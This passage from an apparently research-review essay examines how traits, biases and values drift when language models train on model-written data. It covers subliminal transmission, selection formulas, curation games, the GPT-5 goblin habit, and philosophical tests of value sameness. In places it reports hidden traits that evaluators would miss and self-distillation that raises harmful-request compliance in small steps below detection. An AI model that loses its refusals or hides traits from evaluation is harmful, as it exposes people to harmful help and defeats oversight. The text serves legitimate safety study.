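To check whether the internal reading reflected a real preference, Vo and colleagues took the difference between a tenth-generation student's activations and the original model's, then added it to the original model's activations while it wrote. With no system prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, although the student mentioned none in that setting. Similar differences from control models had no effect. This is good evidence that the students still carried something capable of producing the trait. But the added difference was almost as large as the activations themselves, so the result doesn't show how easily the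 trait would return in ordinary use.

An evaluator who tested these models only without the system prompt would have wrongly concluded that the trait had disappeared. The internal reading would have shown that it remained, but building that reading required the original teachers. An ordinary training pipeline would have no teacher with a known trait to compare against.

### How often a trait gets through

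These three lineages probably make transmission look more reliable than it is. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers, changing only the random seed. All eight mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. At the low end, the first student would have about 440 training examples instead of nearly 29,000.

Two of the three lineages were chosen because their teachers had unusually clean output. In a further lineage, the teacher answered mostly with words, so few examples reached the first student and the trait died out. The 56% and 21% figures therefore describe chains in which the trait gets through, and don't estimate what would happen with a randomly chosen teacher. The chosen teachers weren't extreme, though, since at least 61% of the output was kept for six of the eight teachers.

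In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, subliminal learning occurred only when the teacher and student shared a base model or behaved very similarly. They also proved a result that partly explains why. If both models start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't make the student worse at what the teacher was trained to do. Restarted chains meet the condition of shared starting weights in every generation, because all the models come from the same base.

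The training technique also matters. Vo and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports experiments in which the effect disappeared when training changed all the weights, so it may be much weaker in pipelines that train the whole model.

### Biases that grew

Other researchers have found biases that grew through imitation. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, trained GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then continued every 64-token block of the articles, trained further on its own continuations, and repeated this for ten generations. The share of generated articles that a classifier judged right-leaning rose from 53.7% to 67.6% by the sixth generation, then levelled off.

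An unbiased model would have produced about a third of each kind, so the lean came from GPT-2, not from the articles. The lean probably grew partly because GPT-2 always chose the most likely next token in this chain, which favours whatever is already most common.

A simulation by Wang and colleagues shows the same effect with a simple curve. Each generation fitted a curve to 10,000 numbers from the previous one, giving more weight to numbers to which the previous model assigned higher probability. If the weights are those probabilities, each round squares the distribution, as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would. The curve kept narrowing around its peak. When they removed the weights, the curve hardly changed.

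The later figures are hard to interpret because the text became incoherent. By the tenth generation, one article was mostly the words "the president" repeated, and the classifier gave it a 58% probability of being right-leaning. The earlier rise is more convincing because in generation four the same article still had recognizable content, including praise for the president as a man of action.

Adding human text to the training data prevented the growth in right-leaning output. When every round included a random 10% of the original articles, 41.9% of the output was right-leaning after ten generations, less than at the start. When every round kept all earlier data, the right-leaning share was 42.7%.

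Wang and colleagues argue that mixing in original human text can fail to prevent drift. In a second experiment, they used only centrist articles, and the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even with 10% original text in each round. But since the original articles were all centrist, the output was moving towards the human data. The rise looks more like the expected effect of adding human text than a failure of the remedy.

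They also argue that bias and loss of quality come from different parts of the network. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that tracked the bias and 1,033 had weights that tracked text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the roughly 364 expected by chance. This suggests that the two problems are largely independent, but not that they involve separate sets of neurons.

### A growing gap between men and women

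In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied gender bias in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies it wrote itself. In some runs the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, and in others it was given three complete examples and wrote a new one.

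To measure bias, they showed the model real biographies and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a related one. They compared the model's accuracy for men and women in each of 28 professions, then combined the differences into a typical gap. The gap was 13.2 points after training on human biographies. The next table shows how it changed.

| Training data after the first round | Each round starts from | After one more round | Highest | After five more rounds |
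|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations of human openings | the previous model | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continuations of human openings | the same model each time | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| New biographies based on examples | the previous model | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| New biographies based on examples | the same model each time | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

In a control that kept training on the human biographies, the gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 points. Extra training therefore can't explain the increases, and something about the model-written text must have contributed.

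Some of the changes followed familiar stereotypes. In the first chain in the table, the model was better at recognizing male attorneys than female ones, and the gap grew from 20 to 49 points. The alternative to "attorney" was "paralegal", so the model increasingly mistook female attorneys for paralegals. It was also better at recognizing female nurses than male ones, and that gap grew from 9 to 43 points.

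Other changes look like noise. For fashion models, the gap switched from 21 points in women's favour to 24 in men's in a single round. The bias measures also gave conflicting results. In the chain with the largest final gap, the bias score doubled on one benchmark, but on another the model by the end chose stereotyped sentences slightly less often than at the start.

Only one bias gap returned almost to its starting level, and some of that bias may have disappeared just because the model was losing the ability to do the task. By then, the model scored 24.6% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, about the same as guessing, and its accuracy at recognizing professions had fallen from 80% to 72%.

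Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear, based partly on the fact that perplexity kept improving. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and text from a model is easier to predict. Better evidence comes from the first round of the continual chain, where the gap rose by 2.7 points while the general knowledge score barely changed. A developer who monitors only general ability could miss a change like that.

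### Why the results differ

The studies vary in several ways at once:

| Trait | Model size (billions of parameters) | Source of the trait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven personas and beliefs | 1–70 | installed by the researchers | mostly held or faded under imitation |
| Preference for owls | 7 | installed by the researchers | faded slowly |
| Right-leaning news | 0.1 | already in the model | grew, then levelled off |
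| Gender gap | 0.5 | already in the model, and larger after training on human text | mostly grew |

The biases grew in the two smallest models, so size may explain the growth. Small models may copy less accurately and rely more often on their strongest associations. But no one has tested the same trait with the same method across this range of sizes. Roe and colleagues included models with 1 and 3 billion parameters in their document chains and found that growth was rare in those models too.

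Carrying the weights forward from round to round doesn't explain the difference either. GPT-2 did train continually, but the gender gap also widened in chains that restarted every round. Much of that increase came in the first round, and later changes were smaller and less consistent, so the process was close to idempotent. The model trained continually to imitate its own documents showed no significant growth.

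Where the trait came from is a better explanation. GPT-2 produced mostly right-leaning text even after training on balanced articles, and the Qwen model already had a gender gap before the experiment. Their pretrained weights could keep reinforcing these tendencies. Roe and colleagues mostly installed traits that were weak in the initial model, so each restart tended to weaken them. Iterated learning theory also predicts this, because a chain tends to move towards what its learners already favour.

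An experiment by Kovač and colleagues fits this account. They made five collections of tweets by US senators, drawing between 0% and 100% of each from the left-wing part of the data, and ran their restarted 20-generation chains on each collection. Strong leans in either direction weakened, a moderate left-wing lean strengthened, and a moderate right-wing lean turned into a left-wing one.

A pull towards a single point could produce all three effects. If the models tend towards a point between the moderately and the strongly left-wing collections, chains that start further left would become more moderate, those that start just to the right of that point would move further left, and moderately right-wing chains would cross the centre. The shifts were also largest for the most extreme collections, as the drift equation predicts for a pull towards one point. A growing bias can therefore be moving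 towards a stable level, and will not necessarily keep growing.

Hopelessness is harder to explain this way. The initial models scored below 5 out of 100 for it, yet it grew more often than any other trait when Roe and colleagues repeated their supervised chains. Many of those models had collapsed into repeated apologies, which the judge may have scored as extreme hopelessness. Sycophancy fits the explanation better, since the initial models already scored 20 or more for it and it could grow without making them less fluent.

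If this explanation is right, experiments with installed traits will underestimate how much a model's existing biases can grow. Researchers could test this directly by installing the same trait at the same strength in two models, one of which already tended to show it, and running identical chains from both.

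## Self-training with selection or a repeated push

Roe and colleagues found that traits grew most reliably when preference training favoured the newest model's answers in every generation. Selecting which outputs train the next model can have a similar effect, because selection tends to move a trait in the same direction every round, whereas sampling drift alone moves it up or down at random.

The size of this push follows from a little algebra, which population geneticists know as the Price equation. Suppose a model writes a pool of candidate answers, and each has a score z for some trait. Let w be how often a candidate appears in the next training set compared with the average candidate, so that w averages 1. The average trait score in the training set is then the average of w × z, and it differs from the pool's average by

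average(w × z) − average(z) = covariance of w and z

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. If the next model reproduces the average of its training data, then

change = spread of z × correlation between w and z × spread of w

In practice, a judge usually scores every candidate and keeps the best few. If its scores follow a bell curve and the trait rises in a straight line with them, the formula becomes

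change ≈ spread × agreement × intensity

Here the spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the candidates, and agreement is the correlation between the judge's scores and the trait. Intensity is how far the average score of the kept candidates lies above the pool's average, in standard deviations. It is about 0.56 for keeping the better of two candidates, 0.95 for the best two of six and 1.27 for the single best of six. When the judge keeps two of six, intensity is close enough to 1 to leave out:

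change per round ≈ spread × agreement

In the earlier example, 30% of a model's answers advise an unhappy employee to resign. If those answers are coded as 1 and the others as 0, the spread is √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.46. With an agreement of 0.1, the share of "resign" answers rises by about 4.6 points in one round. This may happen only because the judge scores confident answers higher, and those answers recommend resigning a little more often.

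If the next model learns from M kept answers, sampling error is about 0.46/√M per round. The push overtakes the accumulated sampling error after about 1/(agreement² × M) rounds. With 10,000 kept answers, the push from an agreement of only 0.01 matches the sampling error in a single round. An auditor would need about 40,000 scored candidates to distinguish an agreement that small from zero.

The next table follows an attitude that starts in 10% of answers, with a constant agreement of 0.2 and no sampling error.

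| Round | Share with the attitude | Spread | Change in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.30 | +6 points |
| 5 | 51% | 0.50 | +10 points |
| 10 | 94% | 0.23 | +5 points |

The rise is fastest near 50%, where the answers vary most, and slows as they become uniform. With an agreement of 0.01, the climb from 10% to 90% would take about 185 rounds instead of nine. Selection can't increase an attitude that no candidate expresses until something else introduces it.

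### A test on two small models

A five-week project in 2026 on what its author calls value dynamics tested this forecast on real training loops. The author fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, open models with about 4 and 7 billion parameters, either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. The author measured risk preference as the share of answers that chose the gamble. The models trained on insecure code answered three questions about their own coding habits, and the untuned version of each model scored how insecure the described habits were, from 0 to 1. This score reflects how the models described their coding, which may differ from the code they would write.

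In each round, a model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred, and the model then trained on those. The loops differed in the judge and in the source of the answers and alternatives. The trait was measured again after every round, on prompts not used in training.

The simplest forecast is that the next model's trait score will equal the average score of the answers the judge kept. Over 340 rounds, its average error was 0.081 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. Spread multiplied by agreement explained about 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the pool.

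The author also used the first-round measurements to forecast the whole run, holding spread and agreement fixed, accounting for where the candidates came from, and applying the rule repeatedly. The forecast of the final trait score had an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. The error grew only from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. Most of the change in the trait score happened early, and the score then levelled off.

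A forecast of no change is easy to beat once a judge has a clear preference. The final scores had a standard deviation of 0.37, where the largest possible is about 0.5, so many runs probably ended near one extreme or the other. A forecast that used only the sign of the agreement might therefore have done fairly well too. Stronger evidence for the formula is that it also predicted the size of single steps and, with noise added, reproduced other features of the runs. Simulated runs changed direction 1.22 times on average, compared with 1.20 for real runs. Their final scores varied about as much as the real ones, and 89% of the real final scores fell inside the simulation's 80% range.

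Agreement is the least reliable part of the forecast because it depends on which answers the judge sees, and training keeps changing those answers. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, agreement shifted enough that the trait rose in some runs and fell in others, a split that can't be predicted from the first round. Sampling error affected the direction of the push in these runs, so chance early in a loop can decide which direction selection later reinforces.

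Two further experiments each changed one factor. In one loop, the answers had become so uniform that the trait had stopped changing, and adding answers from the original model restored enough variation for the judge's choices to shift it again. In another, the trait had risen nearly to the top of the scale, and a judge that always picked the least risky answer reversed the rise. Each result comes from a single experiment. All the loops were short, used small models and trained only by imitating the kept answers, so the formula still needs testing on longer loops and on preference training.

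The training method probably matters. Bhatia and colleagues trained models on the same data with different preference-training algorithms, and the resulting models had different values. Even so, the data can help predict the effects of training in advance. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels took a model's activations on preferred and rejected answers and compared them with directions that represent values. From these comparisons alone, they predicted how preference training would change the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.74.

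Noise in the judge's scores lets some candidates win through luck, and the next generation inherits only the real part of their advantage. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines loops that repeatedly adopt whichever candidate scores best on a test. After 19 generations, the loops' own scores overstated their gains by an average of 10.8 points with the smallest test set and 1.8 points with the largest. A developer who tracks a value with the same scores that select the training data could therefore overestimate how much that value has improved.

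### Where repeated selection ends

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the end state for a loop with one unchanging judge. Their example is an image generator that offers a user several pictures, only one of which the user selects and adds to a public data set. In their model, the user sees K outputs and picks one with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's reward, a number for how much the user likes it. If the next model copies the selected outputs perfectly and K is large, the probability of each output x becomes

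p(t+1)(x) = p(t)(x) × e^r(x) / average of e^r

Over many rounds, a slight preference can spread an attitude to most of a model's answers. Suppose answers that express a particular attitude have a reward 0.1 higher than the rest, so that the judge would choose them 52.5% of the time in a head-to-head comparison. Each round multiplies their odds by e^0.1, or about 1.105. After 50 rounds their odds are 148 times higher, so an attitude that began in 10% of answers appears in 94%. If the judge compares only two answers at a time, the same change takes about 100 rounds.

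After t rounds, the probability of an output is proportional to its original probability times e^(t × r), where r is the output's reward. Preference training with a separate reward model has the same solution if the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a weight of 1/t. Ten rounds of selection therefore have the same effect as one long round of preference training with a penalty weight of 1/10. Each round may look restrained, but the equivalent penalty falls as rounds are added.

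Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r is the judge's score, rises in every round by an amount that depends on the variance of e^r. This is the selection formula applied to the judge's preference. The loop ends with only the highest-scoring outputs among those the first model could produce. If three answers tie for the top score and originally had probabilities of 6%, 3% and 1%, they end with 60%, 30% and 10%. In theory, the original model's attitudes survive only where the judge scores the alternatives equally. In a real loop, sampling drift would eventually remove some of those as well.

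They illustrated this with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images and trained on a selected 2,500 of them. When selection favoured images that a classifier recognized as airplanes, almost all of the generator's images were airplanes within ten rounds. In a second experiment, selection favoured images that the classifier was confident about, regardless of class. The ten classes still became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some of them, which shows that a judge can change a trait that isn't in its instructions.

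Human data counteract the push. When two thirds of each training set was real images, the classes stayed about equally common, while the reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can move from its original data, but it holds only if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, which is a quarter when a user picks one image out of four.

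The attitude in the earlier table shows how much the human share can matter. Suppose human text expresses the attitude 10% of the time, and the judge's agreement with it stays at 0.2. The chain then settles where the pull towards human text balances the push from selection:

| Human share of each training set | Where the attitude settles |
|---|---|
| None | almost 100% of answers |
| 10% | 81% |
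| 25% | 39% |
| 50% | 18% |

In the chains described earlier, 10% human data was often enough to limit the damage from sampling error, but it is much less effective against a steady push. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports a similar result for an image generator when an attacker interferes with the selection. Adding real images moved the output closer to the real data, but adding only a small amount did not defend against the attack.

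The theory also covers only a model that trains on its own outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train partly on each other's outputs. With enough real data, both models still stabilize, but more human selection for one model can leave it less aligned with its users. Selection changes the first model's outputs, which changes the second model trained on them. The first model then trains on the second model's changed outputs, and if these are worse by the standards of the first model's users, the harm can outweigh the direct benefit of selection. In the paper's experiments with trained models, more selection also did not always improve alignment.

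### An owner, a public and an impossibility theorem

Most public models face at least two kinds of selection. Developers choose what a model learns from, and users choose which outputs to share and keep online. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies the two together over repeated rounds. In each round, an "owner" filters the training data, the model trains on the result, and a "public" selects which of the new model's outputs join the pool for the next round.

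The end state depends on how far the owner and the public agree. If they have the same favourite outputs, all other outputs disappear exponentially fast. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. If they have no favourites in common, the paper finds that the owner decides which outputs survive and the public can only choose among those.

The last case depends on how the public's choices enter training. Suppose the outputs the public selected made up the entire next pool. With large pools, the owner's choice would multiply each output's probability by e^(owner's reward), and the public's choice would multiply it by e^(public's reward). The order doesn't matter, so the chain would end with the outputs that have the highest total reward, which could be a compromise that each side ranks second. So the owner's advantage comes from controlling the training data, not simply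 from choosing first.

The paper's main theorem starts from two parties whose sets of favourite outputs differ. It also assumes that both choose by the e^r rule, that their preferences never change, that training copies the selected data perfectly, and that the original data shrink to a negligible share. Under these assumptions, no loop is supposed to have all three of the following properties:

- **Full coverage.** Outputs that are favourites of the owner alone and outputs that are favourites of the public alone both keep some share of the total forever.
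- **Symmetric influence.** Swapping the two parties' preferences would leave the end state the same.
- **Independence from the start.** Any two initial models that can produce every possible output lead to the same end state.

Full coverage would protect minority views, symmetric influence would stop either party from dominating, and independence from the start would prevent an early accident from becoming permanent. But in the loop that Falahati and colleagues describe, full coverage fails even when the other two conditions are not required. Their earlier results show that the public's separate favourites always disappear, and that the owner's also disappear whenever the two parties share a favourite.

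They overstate the theorem by presenting it as a limit on every loop that uses this choice rule. A loop can meet all three conditions if the two parties each select half of every training set from a large pool. Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B. One party gives A a reward 2 points higher than B, and the other gives B a reward 2 points higher than A. If A starts at 10% of answers, it rises to 23% after one round and 37% after two, then settles at 50%. It also settles at 50% if it starts at 90%. So both answers survive, the parties have equal influence, and the result doesn't depend on the starting share.

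This works because a judge whose favourite is rare picks it far more often than it occurs in the pool. If the two judges' scores were averaged instead, A and B would tie, and sampling drift would determine which one survived. If the judges took turns and the one that favours A selected 60% of the training set, A would end up at about 63%, whereas a 60:40 average of their scores would eventually eliminate B.

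Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) develop the general theory of such loops in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. If the two judges' favourites differ enough and no compromise output does well with both, each judge's favourites end up as a share of the model's outputs close to the share of the data that judge selects. When several outputs tie as one judge's favourites, their proportions within that share still depend on the initial model, and the impossibility theorem's third condition can fail in this case.

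In a 30-round test on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one judge selected for helpfulness and another for safety. Selection for helpfulness alone made the model less safe, and selection for safety alone made it less helpful. When each judge made half the selections, both scores held up and the wording stayed more varied.

Unequal turns worked much less well in their image experiments. With two target classes and equal turns, the generator kept producing a mixture of both. When one judge made only 30% of the selections, the theory predicts a 30:70 mixture, with an entropy (a measure of variety) of at least 0.61, but the measured entropy was 0.04, meaning almost all the images belonged to one class. A value can therefore disappear even when one judge selects for it, if that judge makes too few of the selections.

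### Typical text and text that meets a standard

A judge can favour outputs because they are typical or because they meet some standard. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* compares these two rules using n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. The "descriptive" rule selects text for publication if it is statistically typical of the existing text. The "normative" rule selects text that scores well on a test, such as a valid proof or a working program.

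The endlessly repeating text 00110011… shows the difference. Each symbol is followed by a zero half the time and by a one half the time. A model that predicts each symbol from only the previous one therefore learns to choose zero or one with equal probability at every step. Its text has, on average, the right proportions of zeros, ones and each adjacent pair, but it loses the repeating pattern after one generation.

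The paper proves that a large corpus can stay the same under descriptive publication only if it contains no patterns longer than the models can see. Planning before publishing makes no difference if the models apply no standard of their own. Normative publication can preserve longer patterns. If an editor accepted only text that continued 0011 correctly, the pattern could survive even though no single model in the loop could see all of it.

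The positive half of this theorem is close to one of its assumptions, because it applies to standards that require patterns the models can't produce unaided. The result also requires a gradual rule that gives near misses a lower weight instead of excluding them. The theorem is about n-gram models, whereas modern language models can use thousands of words of context.

The contrast still helps to explain how filtering a model's answers can change what later models produce. Suppose half of a model's answers express some attitude, and a filter accepts 80% of those but only 40% of the rest. Two thirds of the published answers then express the attitude. A model trained on them learns to express it two thirds of the time, even before its own answers are filtered. Repeating the filtering and training raises the share to 80% and then 89%.

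Whether selection limits drift in a model's values depends on what the judge compares outputs to. If the judge approves whatever sounds normal for the current model, a slightly changed value becomes normal in the next round. A fixed standard, such as a written statement of the intended values, can keep pulling the model back, but it protects only what the judge checks. The paper gives the example of public text in which only finished solutions survive. This makes good results easier to copy but removes the failed attempts that teach a learner how to search for them.

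### Goblins in successive GPT-5 models

In 2025 and 2026, selection changed commercial models over several releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. No evaluation or training measurement had flagged the habit. OpenAI investigated after users complained that the model sounded overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked to have them included.

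The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced it to a cause. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as common per response as elsewhere. During reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores for its answers, one reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared how this reward scored answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the data sets, it gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

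In terms of the selection formula, the reward was correlated with a trait nobody had intended to reward. The 76.2% figure measures how consistent the correlation was across data sets, not how strong it was, so it can't be used to predict how fast the trait should have grown.

The reward applied only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, yet as training went on, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. This could happen without any reuse of the model's outputs, because all the personalities share the same weights.

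The second part of OpenAI's explanation is that developers fine-tune models on answers from earlier training runs. If those answers contain more goblins than usual, the fine-tuned model is more likely to write about goblins, and its answers may enter the next data set. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with unusual numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

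The evidence that the reward contributed is stronger than the evidence that reuse did. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks and found a consistent difference in their scores. Its account also shows that reused creature examples were in the training data, but gives no measure of their effect. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, which is consistent with the habit passing through the data. However, its training started before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward may also have acted on it directly. Training one copy of the model without the reward and another without the reused creature examples would separate the two effects.

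OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that had encouraged creature words, and filtered those words out of its training data. It also added an instruction to suppress them for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool. Removing the reward stops that push, but a habit can continue through old training examples unless someone removes those too. A filter can search for words like "goblin", but it would be much harder to build one for a slight change in how a model weighs honesty against politeness, because that change has no keyword.

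### A push without a judge

A loop can also apply a repeated push even when nobody selects among its outputs. In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives extra context, such as feedback or an instruction, and the student learns to match the teacher's word probabilities without seeing that context. The updated student becomes the next teacher. Developers use this method to make a model behave permanently as it would with helpful context.

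Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* that repeated self-distillation can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. The models they started with declined or safely answered every harmful request in a small training set, and the context they added was harmless. Compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 31% to as much as 97% in the open model Qwen3 14B, and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 14B.

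These are the largest effects, not typical ones. The researchers saved many versions of each model during training, excluded those that had begun to produce nonsense, and reported the one with the highest combined score for harmful behaviour on two tests. Selecting the highest score exaggerates the result somewhat, but hardly by enough to explain a 66-point rise. A model stopped at an arbitrary point in training might have changed much less.

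The outcome also depended on the setup. Compliance in Qwen3 rose less, to 73% at most, when the student wrote its own practice answers without the added context. A simulated user who accepted refusals and gave friendly feedback still raised compliance to as much as 64%. Some harmless context did not raise compliance, and neither did training on randomly chosen harmless prompts, although the researchers could find particular harmless prompts that did. Ordinary self-distillation therefore doesn't necessarily weaken refusals, but checking the training data for harmful content is not enough to rule out that it will.

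Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the added context slightly changes the first few words of an answer, which seem to largely determine whether a model refuses. Each update makes part of that change permanent, and the teacher in the next round adds to it. The researchers found that the models changed most in those first words, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The individual steps could be very small. The rise from 31% to 97% multiplies the odds of compliance by about 72. If that increase were spread evenly over 100 updates, each update would raise the odds by just over 4%, which at the start would add about one percentage point to the compliance rate. Few safety tests could detect a change that small between one version and the next.

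Among six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the effect grew with size. The smallest model became slightly less compliant, while compliance in the largest rose by 64 points. The researchers propose that larger models respond more strongly to added context, which gives the student a larger difference to learn. In their main experiments, the models' scores on mathematics and instruction-following tests stayed intact, so those tests did not reveal the change in compliance.

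## Whether many small steps keep values the same

In one self-distillation experiment, a model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 31% to as much as 97%, possibly through updates that each added about one percentage point. A developer checking whether the chain of models had kept its values might have seen almost no change by comparing each version only with the one before, while a comparison with the original model would have shown the whole rise.

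Let V(t) be a system's values after generation t, and let d measure the distance between two sets of values. If a single score represents the values, d is just the difference between two scores, ignoring its sign. After n generations, the values have stayed the same under the continuity criterion if

d(V(t), V(t−1)) ≤ e for every t from 1 to n

and under the overall-similarity criterion if

d(V(n), V(0)) ≤ D

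Here e is the largest change that counts as slight, and D is the largest total change that still counts as keeping the same values.

### Continuity and connectedness

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) drew a similar distinction, between psychological connectedness and psychological continuity, in *Reasons and Persons*, while asking what makes someone the same person over time. Psychological connectedness consists of direct connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or continuing to hold a belief or desire. It comes in degrees, and is strong if the number of connections over any day is at least half the number that hold over a day in nearly every actual person's life. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

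Most adults are strongly connected to who they were yesterday, but not to who they were twenty years ago, because they remember little of that time. Strong connectedness is therefore not transitive, meaning it can hold between A and B and between B and C without holding between A and C. Identity is transitive, so Parfit bases the psychological criterion of identity on continuity instead.

A series of AI systems would also drift far from the original if each generation kept 95% of the original's connections that its predecessor had kept. Generation 20 would have 36% of those connections and generation 100 would have 0.6%, although each generation would be closely connected to the one before it.

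Parfit then argues that identity is not what matters most, and that continuity alone is not enough. People could stop loving everyone they now love without any break in continuity, and most would regret it. In one passage of the book he calls connectedness the more important relation, but in a later one he ranks neither above the other.

Parfit's cases also show why it matters which similarities count. Parfit imagines people who reproduce by dividing in two, starting with Eve. The fiftieth in one line of descent, Quinquagesima, is continuous with Eve but may share none of Eve's distinctive features, although both can speak and swim. Likewise, two language models with opposed values will share grammar, facts and most everyday judgments. If d averages over 100 traits and one goes from 0 to 1, the average moves by only 0.01. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) therefore recommends asking the same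 questions over time and assessing drift in each trait as well as in the whole profile.

The two pairs of ideas don't match exactly. A memory connects someone to an experience only if the experience caused the memory, whereas overall similarity requires only resemblance, so an unrelated model that happened to have the same values would pass that test. Resemblance is what matters for judging how a system will act now, but the system's history may help predict how it will change.

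### What a limit on each step guarantees

Because n steps of at most e allow a total change of up to n × e, a developer would have to limit every step to D/n to guarantee a total change of at most D. If D is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit per step is 0.005 for 20 generations and 0.0001 for 1,000. In Kaplan's tests, two scores for an unchanged model typically differed by about 0.03 on this scale, which is far too much to confirm that a step stayed within either limit.

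Limiting the size of each step can permanently bound the total change if the limit shrinks fast enough. If the first step is at most 0.02 and each later limit is 10% smaller than the one before, the total change can never exceed 0.2. If step t may be as large as 0.02/t, the permitted total reaches 0.2 after about 12,000 steps and keeps growing without bound.

The next table shows four chains that start at 0.5 and never move more than 0.02 in one step. The chains match the patterns of drift described earlier.

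| Chain | Change at each step | Distance from start after 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put | none | 0 | 0 |
| Random walk | 0.02 up or down at random | typically 0.09 | typically 0.20 |
| Directed drift | 0.02 up | 0.40 | 0.50, the end of the scale |
| Attraction to 0.9 | 5% of the remaining gap | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The figures for 20 steps are √20 × 0.02 for the random walk, 20 × 0.02 for directed drift, and 0.40 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) for attraction. All four chains pass the continuity test when e is 0.02. When D is 0.1, the chain that stays put passes the overall-similarity test, as do about 74% of random walks. The chains with directed drift and attraction fail it.

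Under attraction, the steps shrink from 0.02 to less than 0.008 by the twentieth generation, but the chain still has another 0.14 to move. Attraction therefore looks increasingly safe to anyone who watches only the size of the steps.

### Opposed values that converge

Suppose we score a system by how often it puts honesty above politeness when the two conflict. System A starts at 0.1 and system B at 0.9, and each generation moves both scores 5% of the remaining distance to 0.5. After 100 generations, both scores are within 0.003 of 0.5, though neither has moved more than 0.02 in one generation.

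Passing the continuity test does not mean that a system's values stayed the same. If it did, A and B would have started with the same values, because their final values match. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 would then represent the same values. Under the overall-similarity criterion, both systems changed a lot, which is the sensible result.

A defender of continuity could restrict it to one direction in time. Parfit makes a similar restriction for Eve's descendants, who are all continuous with Eve, though those on different branches are not continuous with one another. With this restriction, continuity is a good test of gradual descent but not of sameness, because sameness goes both ways. If A's values are the same as B's, then B's are the same as A's.

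Overall similarity isn't transitive either. A score of 0.58 is within 0.1 of both 0.5 and 0.66, but 0.5 and 0.66 are not within 0.1 of each other. This isn't a problem if the reference point stays fixed. But a developer who measures each release against the previous one is applying the continuity criterion with larger steps. A limit of 0.1, with a new reference every ten generations, allows a drift of 0.01 per generation indefinitely.

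A developer could also merge A and B by training one successor equally on the outputs of both, and the successor would probably score about 0.5. Parfit discusses a human version, in which a socialist who loves Wagner fuses with a conservative who hates him and becomes a "tone-deaf floating voter". If socialism and Wagner were all that gave the socialist's life meaning, that fusion might be nearly as bad as death, although Parfit allows that people could welcome other fusions as improvements.

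### Copies that end apart

Two copies of a model could both start out putting honesty first in 50% of conflicts. One could then drift to 90% and the other to 10%, and both would pass the continuity test if each step were only 2 percentage points.

Under Parfit's criterion of identity, a later person is the same as an earlier one only if nobody else is also continuous with the earlier one. If this condition applied to values, making a second copy would change whether the first copy had kept its values, even if nothing about the first copy changed. Parfit concludes that identity can't be what matters, since someone who divides is related to each resulting person in a way that is about as good as ordinary survival. The philosopher David Lewis, whose view Parfit discusses in a separate essay, instead holds that there were two people from the start, who shared their early stages.

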